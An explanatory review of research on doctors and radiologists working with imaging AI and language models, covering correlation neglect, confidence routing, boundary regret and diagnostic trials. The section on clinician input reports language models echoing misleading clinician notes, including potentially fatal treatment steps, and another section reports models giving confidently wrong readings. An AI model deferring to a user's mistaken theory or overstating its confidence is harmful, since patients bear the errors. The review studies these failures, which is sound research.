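Log odds are another way to write a probability, one that lets independent pieces of evidence be added together. A perfect user gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own reading (d), and counts as evidence only what the AI's prediction adds to her reading. The best fit to the data had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own reading.

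Underweighting alone would have been fairly harmless. A radiologist who makes only a quarter of the right adjustment wastes some of the AI's information, but she still moves in the right direction, and if her decision changes, it changes for the better.

The harm comes from the other error, treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own. Suppose that 20% of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a hazy X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 40%. The AI's number is based on the same haze, so if it usually gives about 60% for X-rays this hazy, then 40% is reassuring and she should lower her estimate. A radiologist with the weights above who treats the AI as independent would instead raise her estimate to about 56%, because 40% is twice the usual rate.

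Giving the AI full weight would take her to 73%. Simply urging radiologists to trust the algorithm more could therefore make this mistake worse.

The same thing happened in the data. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their probabilities, while a perfect user would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist's probability in the wrong direction. In these readings, access to the AI increased the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference answer by 0.042, although a perfect user would have cut it by 0.085. In another 25.1%, where the theory predicts that even a user with this bias benefits, the gap shrank by 0.095. In the remaining readings it grew by 0.032, so overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

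People who combine advice of many kinds can count the same information twice, an error called correlation neglect. Someone who hears a rumour from two friends may count it twice even if both friends got it from the same person. Radiologists who work with image-reading algorithms are especially prone to this error because they and the algorithm always start from the same picture.

Another possible explanation is that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one. Agarwal and colleagues tested the clearest version of this, in which a radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. That version can't explain the improvement when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, because radiologists lowered their probabilities in those cases.

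### Why most cases should go to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction should read each case, given how radiologists behave in practice. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

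When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI does even better alone and takes none of her time. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better than the AI, and she does best without seeing its prediction. The two should therefore work together in few cases. Dividing the cases this way is a form of confidence routing, which uses the model's answer when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people.

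For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost increases, the share of cases that involve a radiologist rises to 51%, and the radiologist reads most of those without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, dividing the cases this way reduces harm from errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

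The conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the two errors. If they combined the information perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI, and at $10,000 per missed finding only 21% would go to the AI alone. The policy also deals with one finding at a time. A hospital saves nothing by automating the check for opacity if someone still has to look at the same X-ray for broken ribs and a collapsed lung.

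Practice might correct the errors, too. The participants saw only 50 worked examples before they started, far fewer than they would see in years of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may just have got used to agreeing with it, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate.

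### What newer imaging models change

The models in both experiments are old. A newer one would shrink the group of 148 X-rays if it could clear some of the 42 healthy patients without clearing many of the sick ones. Most recent studies compare overall scores, which are only indirect evidence of whether a newer model could do this.

General-purpose models have quickly improved at reading medical images. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 hard cases, 13 of which were plain X-rays. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini scored 51%. On a 2026 version of the test with 200 cases, Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, according to The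 Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The 2026 test also scored confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Since Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy, its lower score must come mostly from confident wrong answers. The policy of Agarwal and colleagues uses the AI's confidence to decide who reads each case, so a model that is often confidently wrong would keep many of the cases that most need a radiologist.

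AI models may already match less experienced readers on ordinary chest X-rays. In *ReXVQA* (2025), Google's small medical model MedGemma answered 83.84% of questions about 200 cases correctly, against 77.27% for the best of three radiology residents. The comparison included no specialists.

Newer models are also starting to use the clinical history, which was the radiologists' clearest advantage in the 227-person experiment. Axis Imaging News reported in July 2026 that Harrison.ai had launched a model that uses clinical context and earlier images as well as the current one. Harrison.ai says the model passed an exam that certifies UK radiologists. A repeat of the experiment with such a model would have to give the AI the history in every condition.

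A model that scores higher than an expert may still make its errors on different patients. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on 920 chest X-rays. The reference was a CT scan taken within four hours, which avoids grading one radiologist's reading against another's. The system and the physician made partly different errors. Combining their findings caught more disease but also raised more false alarms, so it isn't clear that the combination was better overall.

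The numbers look more impressive for CT scans. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI made 43 errors, the radiologists made 29, and the two together made 7. For bleeding in the brain, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, and the AI found all 12 that the radiologists missed. Counts like these show how much the right combination could achieve. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which calculated a similar gain, describes its figure as a theoretical upper limit that assumes ideal use of the AI, and the radiologists in the 227-person experiment fell well short of that.

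Disagreements between radiologists and a newer AI show how hard it is to achieve that gain. In a Singapore study of breast X-rays, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, junior residents were right in 33% of their disagreements with the AI and consultants in 45%. Always siding with the AI would have been right more often than always siding with the consultant. It would have caught 157 cancers that consultants missed, but missed 66 that they caught.

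## When extra information changes the decision

In the tests for extra knowledge on emergency doctors and chest X-rays, researchers gave experts credit for any information that improved a prediction. Shah and colleagues argue that anyone deciding whether to consult an expert should instead measure decision value, the gain that comes from acting differently because of the expert's information.

Medicine has an older version of this idea for deciding whether to order a test, and Shah and colleagues in effect treat the expert as another test. *How do physicians decide to treat* defines the treatment threshold as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. If a test can't move the patient's risk across that threshold, the doctor should probably not order it, according to *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric,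 uncertain recommendations*.

### Boundary regret

Suppose a hospital can either treat a patient or send them home, and it knows the payoff of each action for a sick patient and for a healthy one. Write U(a, p) for the expected payoff of action a when the probability of disease is p. The model gives a probability p, at which the best action is a_m. The expert then gives an answer h, which changes the probability to p_h. Boundary regret is the loss from keeping the model's chosen action after hearing the expert:

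BR(h) = max_a U(a, p_h) − U(a_m, p_h)

The value of the extra information is zero if the model's action is still the best one, and positive if the new probability falls in the range where another action is better.

The main theorem is that expected boundary regret, averaged over the answers the expert might give, equals the value of consulting her:

E[BR(h)] = E[max_a U(a, p_h)] − max_a U(a, p)

The right-hand side is the expected payoff with her answer minus the expected payoff without it. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities after her possible answers must average out to p. The expected payoff of any one action is a straight-line function of the probability, so the expected payoff of a_m before she answers equals its average expected payoff afterwards. Replacing the last term with that average turns the right-hand side into the left. This is a form of a classical result in decision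 theory, and Shah and colleagues also verified it with the proof checker Lean.

An expert whose information never changes which action is best therefore has no decision value, however much she improves the predictions. Shah and colleagues simulated this by including a safe action that was always best. The human signal improved predictions more in this simulation than in their others, but its boundary regret was zero for every case.

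### One consultation under two sets of payoffs

Suppose the model puts the probability of disease at 0.30. That probability rises to 0.62 if the expert says "yes" and falls to 0.20 if she says "no". She must say "yes" about 24% of the time for the two to average 0.30.

Suppose first that a correct treatment and a correct discharge each earn 1 and errors earn nothing. The threshold is then 0.5, so the model alone would discharge the patient, and a "no" wouldn't change that. After a "yes", the expected payoff is 0.38 for discharging and 0.62 for treating, so the boundary regret is 0.24. Multiplying this by the 24% chance of a "yes" gives the value of the consultation, which is about 0.057, or nearly six more correct decisions per 100 such patients.

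If a correct treatment instead earns 5, treating is better whenever 5p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/6. The model's estimate alone would lead to treatment. Even after a "no", treating has an expected payoff of 1.00, against 0.80 for discharging. Neither answer changes the action, so the consultation does not increase the expected payoff.

The expert knows the same thing in both versions, and her answer reduces the expected squared error by 15% in each. With these probabilities, her answer can improve the decision only if a correct treatment is worth between about 0.6 and 4 times as much as a correct discharge.

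This could matter for the emergency doctors. About 3% of the patients they sent home had an adverse outcome. If wrongly sending someone home is more than about 32 times as bad as admitting them needlessly, the threshold for admission is below 3%, so admitting all of those patients is still better than sending them all home. What the doctors knew about them would then not improve decisions at a hospital that admits everyone by default.

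### The same radiologists under three cost schemes

Shah and colleagues tested the argument on the 500 chest X-rays from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). These were the same images on which eight competition algorithms had agreed so often about collapsed lungs. They studied five radiologists on five findings, for a total of 25 reader-task pairs. They scored each radiologist against the other four, counting a finding as present if at least three of those four had marked it. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the radiologist's yes or no should change the AI's probability. On average, the radiologists' answers improved the predictions considerably.

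The three cost schemes used the same images, readers and AI, and differed only in their payoffs. The last column of the table covers the 10% of cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most.

| Cost scheme | Treatment threshold | Correlation between predictive gain and decision value | Sharpest disagreements with no estimated decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.477 | 11.2% |
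| Missed disease five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | 28.3% |
| Needless treatment five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | 97.4% |

When errors were weighted equally, the correlation was positive for all 25 pairs, so a test of extra knowledge would have been a fair guide to decision value. In the last scheme, the AI's probabilities were rarely near the 5/6 threshold, so a radiologist could seldom move one across it. For 18 of the 25 pairs, no case had any estimated decision value. The −0.112 is therefore an average over only seven pairs, and the 97.4% is more informative.

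Shah and colleagues write that the gap between knowledge and decision value is widest in high-stakes decisions where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Their results only partly support this. The 97.4% figure comes from the scheme that counts needless treatment as the worse error, but in much of medicine missing a disease is worse. Under the scheme that counts a missed disease as worse, the radiologists still had some estimated decision value in more than 70% of the sharpest disagreements.

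### Who should get the radiologist's time

Shah and colleagues compared several ways to choose which cases radiologists should review when they can't review them all. Each ranked the cases before any radiologist had seen them. Their own method estimates how likely the radiologist is to say yes or no, calculates the boundary regret for each answer, and ranks cases by their expected boundary regret. Reviewed cases got the best action given the radiologist's answer, and the rest kept the AI's action.

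The table gives the payoff gained per 100 patients, compared with no review. With equal costs, this is the number of extra correct decisions.

| Cost scheme | Share reviewed | Expected boundary regret | Closeness to threshold | Closeness to 50% | Expected predictive gain | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 4.59 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Equal | 10% | 8.83 | 7.43 | 7.43 | 4.55 | 3.92 |
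| Equal | 20% | 16.38 | 14.38 | 14.38 | 9.15 | 7.61 |
| Equal | 50% | 33.25 | 27.97 | 27.97 | 25.44 | 20.22 |
| Missed disease worse | 5% | 5.14 | 4.90 | 4.29 | 3.30 | 3.13 |
| Missed disease worse | 10% | 9.99 | 9.65 | 7.68 | 6.10 | 5.34 |
| Missed disease worse | 20% | 19.14 | 18.89 | 14.86 | 12.86 | 10.89 |
| Missed disease worse | 50% | 41.13 | 41.61 | 29.55 | 30.69 | 26.64 |

When the radiologist could review only a few cases, choosing those where the radiologist was expected to improve the prediction most did little better than choosing at random. This is the best evidence for the paper's practical claim, because a hospital that relied on a test of the radiologist's extra knowledge might choose cases for review this way.

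Boundary regret has a much smaller advantage over reviewing the cases closest to the treatment threshold. When missed disease and needless treatment counted as equally bad, it did better on at least 20 of the 25 pairs at every budget. When missed disease counted as worse, the two methods mostly tied, and boundary regret was slightly behind at the 50% budget. When needless treatment counted as worse, neither method gained more than about 0.3 per 100 patients. Shah and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to predict when the radiologist would improve the decision. A simple version did badly, but when both errors counted equally, a small decision tree gained 15.23 at the 20% budget, compared with 16.38 for boundary regret.

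Confidence routing should measure confidence by how far a case's predicted probability is from the treatment threshold. When missed disease was the worse error, the usual method of choosing cases near 50% lost about a fifth of the gain at the 20% budget.

A review also takes a person's time, which the table leaves out. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ask a person a question only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting them. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis. When many agents share one person, though, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, because which question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue.

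### A weak baseline and its probabilities

The gains in the table are large partly because the AI was poor. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, reviewing a random half of the cases produced 20 extra correct decisions per 100 patients, or about 40 per 100 reviewed. The AI must therefore have been wrong at least 40% of the time. According to image counts in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), the five findings are present on average in about 18% of the images in this test set, so answering "absent" every time would have been right about 82% of the time.

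A likely reason is the way the AI's probabilities were set. The AI comes from a software library described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which rescales each output so that 0.5 marks the cut-off with the largest gap between true and false positive rates. For a rare finding, the real probability at that cut-off may be far below 50%. Shah and colleagues then calibrated the outputs by dividing the log odds by a constant, which leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged. The regression that adds the radiologist's answer can correct this error, but the AI alone gets no such correction. Some of the gain credited to radiologists is therefore probably recalibration, which doesn't need a radiologist. Fitting the same regression without the radiologist's answer would give a fairer baseline for the AI.

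The theorem assumes the probabilities are right, and the method is sensitive to errors in them. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues shifted the model's log odds by 1, which raises a probability of 50% to 73%. About half of the cases with no decision value then got a positive score.

Better models already existed in 2019, when Irvin and colleagues' own model outperformed all three comparison radiologists on three of these five findings. The sizes of the gains are therefore a poor guide to what a radiologist would add to a model from 2026. The paper's second dataset, which pairs highly accurate image classifiers with people labelling everyday photographs, may be a better guide to strong models. Even with equal costs, about 96% of the sharpest disagreements had no estimated decision value, because the classifiers were usually too confident for one person's answer to change the best action.

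### Unknown costs and missing actions

In practice, hospitals rarely know the payoffs. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used five approaches to find the risk of a blood clot at which hospital patients should get preventive drugs. The thresholds ranged from 0.3% to 5.4%. About 75% of 41,036 patients would have qualified for the drugs at the lowest threshold, compared with 0.2% at the highest. The median doctor in the paper's survey called a 5% risk high, but doctors who used a risk calculator prescribed as if the threshold were about 0.55%.

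Ranking cases with the wrong error weights can lose most of the benefit of choosing them carefully. Shah and colleagues ranked cases as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results with missed disease counted as five times as bad. At a 20% budget, this ranking gained about 12.5 per 100 patients, compared with 19.1 for the ranking that used the correct weights and 10.9 for random choice. The two rankings selected none of the same patients.

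One response is to report results for a range of costs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) does this for judges and a risk score used in bail hearings. The preferred decision-maker depends on how bad it is to demand cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether one source of information is more valuable than another under a family of payoffs. In its X-ray example, which used blood tests instead of other radiologists' votes as the reference answer, the radiologists' reports added information to all five AI models.

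The value of a consultation depends on the available actions as much as on their payoffs. For the patient at 0.30, with a correct treatment worth 5, the consultation was worth nothing. Suppose the hospital can also keep the patient overnight, which earns 4 if they are ill and 0.8 if they aren't. Observation is now the best action at 0.30 and after a "no", but treatment is best after a "yes", so the same consultation is worth about 0.075. If the action is a quantity, such as a dose or the size of an order, almost any change in the estimate can change the best choice. Boundary regret is defined for a finite list of actions, so it is then less useful for separating knowledge from decision value.

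### What a single decision leaves out

The radiologists in the experiment gave only a yes or no. In a real report they would also describe where the abnormality is and what else might explain it, which could change which test comes next. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) values explanations by the same standard, the decisions they improve. This standard leaves out a patient's wish to understand or challenge a decision. It also leaves out accountability, since a review that confirms the AI's action has a boundary regret of zero. As Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, a human must sometimes make the final decision for legal or other reasons.

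Information may also become useful only later. Schechtman and colleagues point out that college advisers work with a student over many meetings, so a test of one decision can miss expertise that builds up. Expert reviews also produce information that is useful later. If a hospital sends radiologists only the cases with high AI scores, it stops collecting their readings on the others and may not notice when the AI gets worse on those.

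A fact's value can also depend on what else the decision-maker knows. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that the AI's records lack, and used an optimisation program to calculate each fact's value. Losses run from 0 for a perfect plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. In a task about scheduling shared rides, knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride was worth nothing on its own but 0.141 once the other facts were known. The value of knowing one vehicle's return deadline fell from 0.353 to 0.007 under the same change. An audit that tested each fact separately would have missed the ride limit's value.

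Current models are poor at finding out which of these facts matter. Tang and colleagues tested four models, three of which asked questions regularly. Before submitting a first plan, those three learned 39–52% of the facts that would change it and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that wouldn't. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when it had every fact at the start, but 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

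## Doctors diagnosing with language models

A language model can read a written description of a patient, name the likely disease and suggest the next test. Researchers who ask whether doctors improve on this make three comparisons: doctors alone against the model alone, doctors with the model against doctors without it, and doctors with the model against the model alone. Only the third measures what the doctors add, and the October 2026 meta-analysis found that few studies of generative AI include it. A trial can therefore truthfully report that a model made doctors much more accurate, even if doctors using the model were less accurate than the model alone.

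### Three trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known trial, and ran for a month at the end of 2023. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's model GPT-4. Graders gave points for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

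Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, yet GPT-4 alone scored far higher than doctors with or without it. One explanation was that the doctors had little practice at writing prompts. The grading may also have favoured the model, because it can write out the evidence for every diagnosis at length, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may not.

Goh and colleagues' second trial, published in 2025, had 92 doctors decide how to manage patients in five cases. This time, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, and they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

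In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases from the first trial to test whether a better way for doctors and the AI to work together would help. They wrote a long prompt that told GPT-4 to analyse the case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with GPT-4. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first and could then revise.

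| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial, management | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The Goh figures are medians and the Everett figures are averages. (Everett and colleagues' abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%.)

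The new way of working made GPT-4 much more useful to the doctors. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as in the first trial, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement. But neither group of doctors scored higher than GPT-4 alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. Doctors who copied every one of GPT-4's answers would also have scored 87%, so scoring close to the model doesn't show that the doctors added anything.

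Seeing the AI's analysis first raised doctors' scores for final diagnoses and next steps by 8.9 points. Among doctors who answered first, scores for these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 8%.

### Newer models, real emergencies and harder cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the cases from both Goh trials to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It scored 97% on diagnosis, but with only six cases this was not significantly better than the doctors' scores. On the five management cases it scored 89%, more than double the score of GPT-4 or of doctors using GPT-4. Because those doctors used GPT-4, the comparison doesn't show what they would have added to o1-preview.

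Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real emergency patients, chosen at random at a Boston hospital. Two experienced doctors and OpenAI's o1 each read every patient's record as it stood at three moments and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who wrote them, and could almost never tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

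| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better of the two doctors by nine patients at triage but only two at admission. By admission, the record contained much more of what nurses and doctors had asked, observed and suspected. A model that reads such a record is already using doctors' judgment, as with the full charts of bleeding patients.

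At triage, o1 missed 25 of the 76 patients, and the totals don't show how many of those 25 the two doctors got right.

epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a test of 21 language models on standardised cases. The models did relatively well at final diagnosis and management but consistently badly at differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. That seems to conflict with o1's lead at triage, where graders also scored a list of possible diseases. The two studies may have scored the lists differently, since Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit for including the right disease, whatever else was on the list.

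Most of these cases present all the available facts at the start, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark Microsoft built around those decisions. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and chooses when to commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice.

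Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. Using o3, MAI-DxO reached about the same accuracy for $2,397 per case, or 85.5% for $7,184.

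Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a later study, published in *Science* in October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the doctors.

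The doctors were generalists, who in practice would usually refer a baffling patient to a specialist, so 36% is a low estimate of what the medical profession could do with such cases. This matters less for the typical emergencies, where the gap was still 33 points. But as with the Boston emergencies, we can't tell from the totals whether a doctor could improve on MAI-DxO's 83%.

### Twenty-three doctors and a system for rare diseases

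*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) tested doctors working with a newer system, a program that sends each case to several language models and has learned from past cases how to weigh their answers. The study used 1,287 written cases, 371 of them involving rare diseases, and included 23 doctors from 10 hospitals.

To succeed on a rare case, a doctor or the system had to get every stage right: suspecting a rare disease at the first visit, diagnosing it, choosing a treatment and predicting the outcome. RareLens succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases (about 79 patients), doctors with its help in 10.0% (about 37), and doctors alone in 0.8% (about 3).

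The scores are low because one mistake at any stage fails the whole case, and many cases failed at the first stage. Doctors alone suspected a rare disease in only 37% of the patients who had one, compared with 78% for RareLens and 57% for doctors who had seen its output. Seeing the output closed a little under half the gap between the doctors and RareLens, with hardly any increase in false alarms. After seeing it, doctors corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers at this stage and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones.

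The doctors had to commit to an answer before seeing RareLens's suggestion. Chen and colleagues think this may have made the doctors reluctant to change their minds, especially when the suggestion was an unusual disease, though they didn't test this.

Doctors did much better with RareLens, but leaving the final answers to them would have lost half of RareLens's successes. According to Bokov and colleagues, reviews from 2026 also find that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely, and many of the underlying studies are at risk of bias.

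### Refusing good advice and following bad advice

An assisted doctor can do worse than the model by rejecting its correct advice. She can also over-rely on the model, following it when it is wrong and her own judgment would have been right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that show how much each kind of mistake reduced accuracy.

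In one study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer chosen by an AI assistant called CORA, along with passages from the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it cited. The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The counts can be arranged by who was right at the start:

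| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Number of answers | Doctor's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done about five points better by copying it every time. But they had been right in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 94%.

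Most of the shortfall came from the 61 cases in which doctors stuck to a wrong answer after seeing the right one. In 17 other cases, doctors gave up a correct answer because they over-relied on CORA, and in 6 more they dropped a correct answer even though CORA agreed with it. The 17 may still matter disproportionately to a hospital, because the doctors would have diagnosed those patients correctly without the AI.

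The sources seem to have influenced which advice the doctors accepted. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, but only 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no source that supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought one did.

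Those percentages don't show that adding citations causes over-reliance. Every answer came with citations, and Chanda and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the doctors thought the citations supported the answer. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly. The doctors also had good reason to consider the sources, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. But they may have demanded too much of the sources. Even among cases where the doctor saw no support and only one of them was right, CORA was right in 50 and the doctor in 25.

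CORA's 87.5% may overstate its accuracy, because the questions came from public collections that could have been in the training data of its underlying model, the open-weight Llama 4 Scout. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, a version of CORA based on Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time, although open-ended questions are also harder.

### When the doctor's notes change the model's answer

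Doctors and language models influence each other. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Some models were run at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed each case first alone and then with notes from an imaginary clinician. It was instructed to make its own analysis both times.

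Notes from an "expert" made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis. Some of that gain must be copying, because the expert's list contained it. In another version, the list left out the correct diagnosis, and the models did 5.4 points worse on average than they had alone.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 29.8 points after reading the misleading notes. GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

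The misleading notes also recommended next steps that could harm the patient, which clinicians had sorted by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps in the worst category, which could lead to death, while GPT-5 at its highest setting repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes.

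A doctor who tells the model her theory before asking it for a diagnosis may therefore get her own theory back. If she takes that as independent confirmation, she counts the same information twice, as the radiologists did.

The trial by Everett and colleagues shows signs of the same problem. They checked 29 cases in which the AI answered first and 29 in which the doctor did. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the doctor-first cases, even though the prompt asked for separate analyses. A doctor can easily get an independent second opinion by having the model answer before it reads hers.

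### Pooling opinions instead of editing one

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses that doctors had written for 2,133 cases with the answers of five language models. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of only doctors or groups of only models. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different kinds of mistakes.

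This is compatible with the trials in which assisted doctors did worse than the model or only matched it. In those trials, one doctor saw one model's answer and decided how to use it. In the mixed groups, people and models answered separately, and a formula combined their answers.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, each doctor is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that two doctors who are both wrong never name the same disease, since there are hundreds of possibilities. A single doctor then adds nothing to the model's accuracy, because the best policy when they disagree is to side with the model. The model alone is right in 28% of all cases, and the doctor alone in only 13%.

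With a second doctor, the team can follow the model unless both doctors name the same other disease. Whenever that happens, the doctors are right. The model is wrong in 20% of cases, and both doctors are right in about 42% of those, so accuracy rises from 80% to about 88%. The two doctors improve on the model even though each is much less accurate than it is, and nobody has to judge when to trust it.

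Much of this gain disappears if the doctors see the model's answer first. Suppose that when the model is wrong, each doctor abandons a correct answer half the time. Both doctors are then right in about 11% of the cases the model misses, and accuracy rises to only 82%.

Real groups will gain less than the example suggests, because their members tend to get the same hard cases wrong. The gain also shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same two doctors would add about two points, and the hospital would have to pay both of them to read every case. The models in the 2025 study are several generations old, so its result is better evidence that pooling works than of how much it would help today.

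### What a written case leaves out

By the time a case is written up, someone has talked to the patient, examined them and decided which facts to record. In the RareLens study, even the first-visit information included physical examination findings.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that neither the doctors nor the model in their study could hear how distressed a patient sounded or look at a scan. They also warn that clinicians have tidied up many test cases, which may make models look better than they would with messier records.

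Doctors usually have this side information, but not in a text-only test. A family doctor may know that a man never complains, so the fact that he came in about a mild stomach ache is itself a bad sign. Newer models are very good at reasoning from the same file a doctor gets, but tests of that skill provide little evidence about the judgment of a doctor who can see and question the patient.

MAI-DxO's benchmark restores some of the missing fact-gathering, because the doctor or AI has to choose the questions. But the Gatekeeper answers clearly in medical language, while a real patient may forget a drug they take or understate how much they drink. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that a language model may not help members of the public identify a condition, even when the model does well alone. Getting the right facts from a worried person may be a large part of what doctors contribute.

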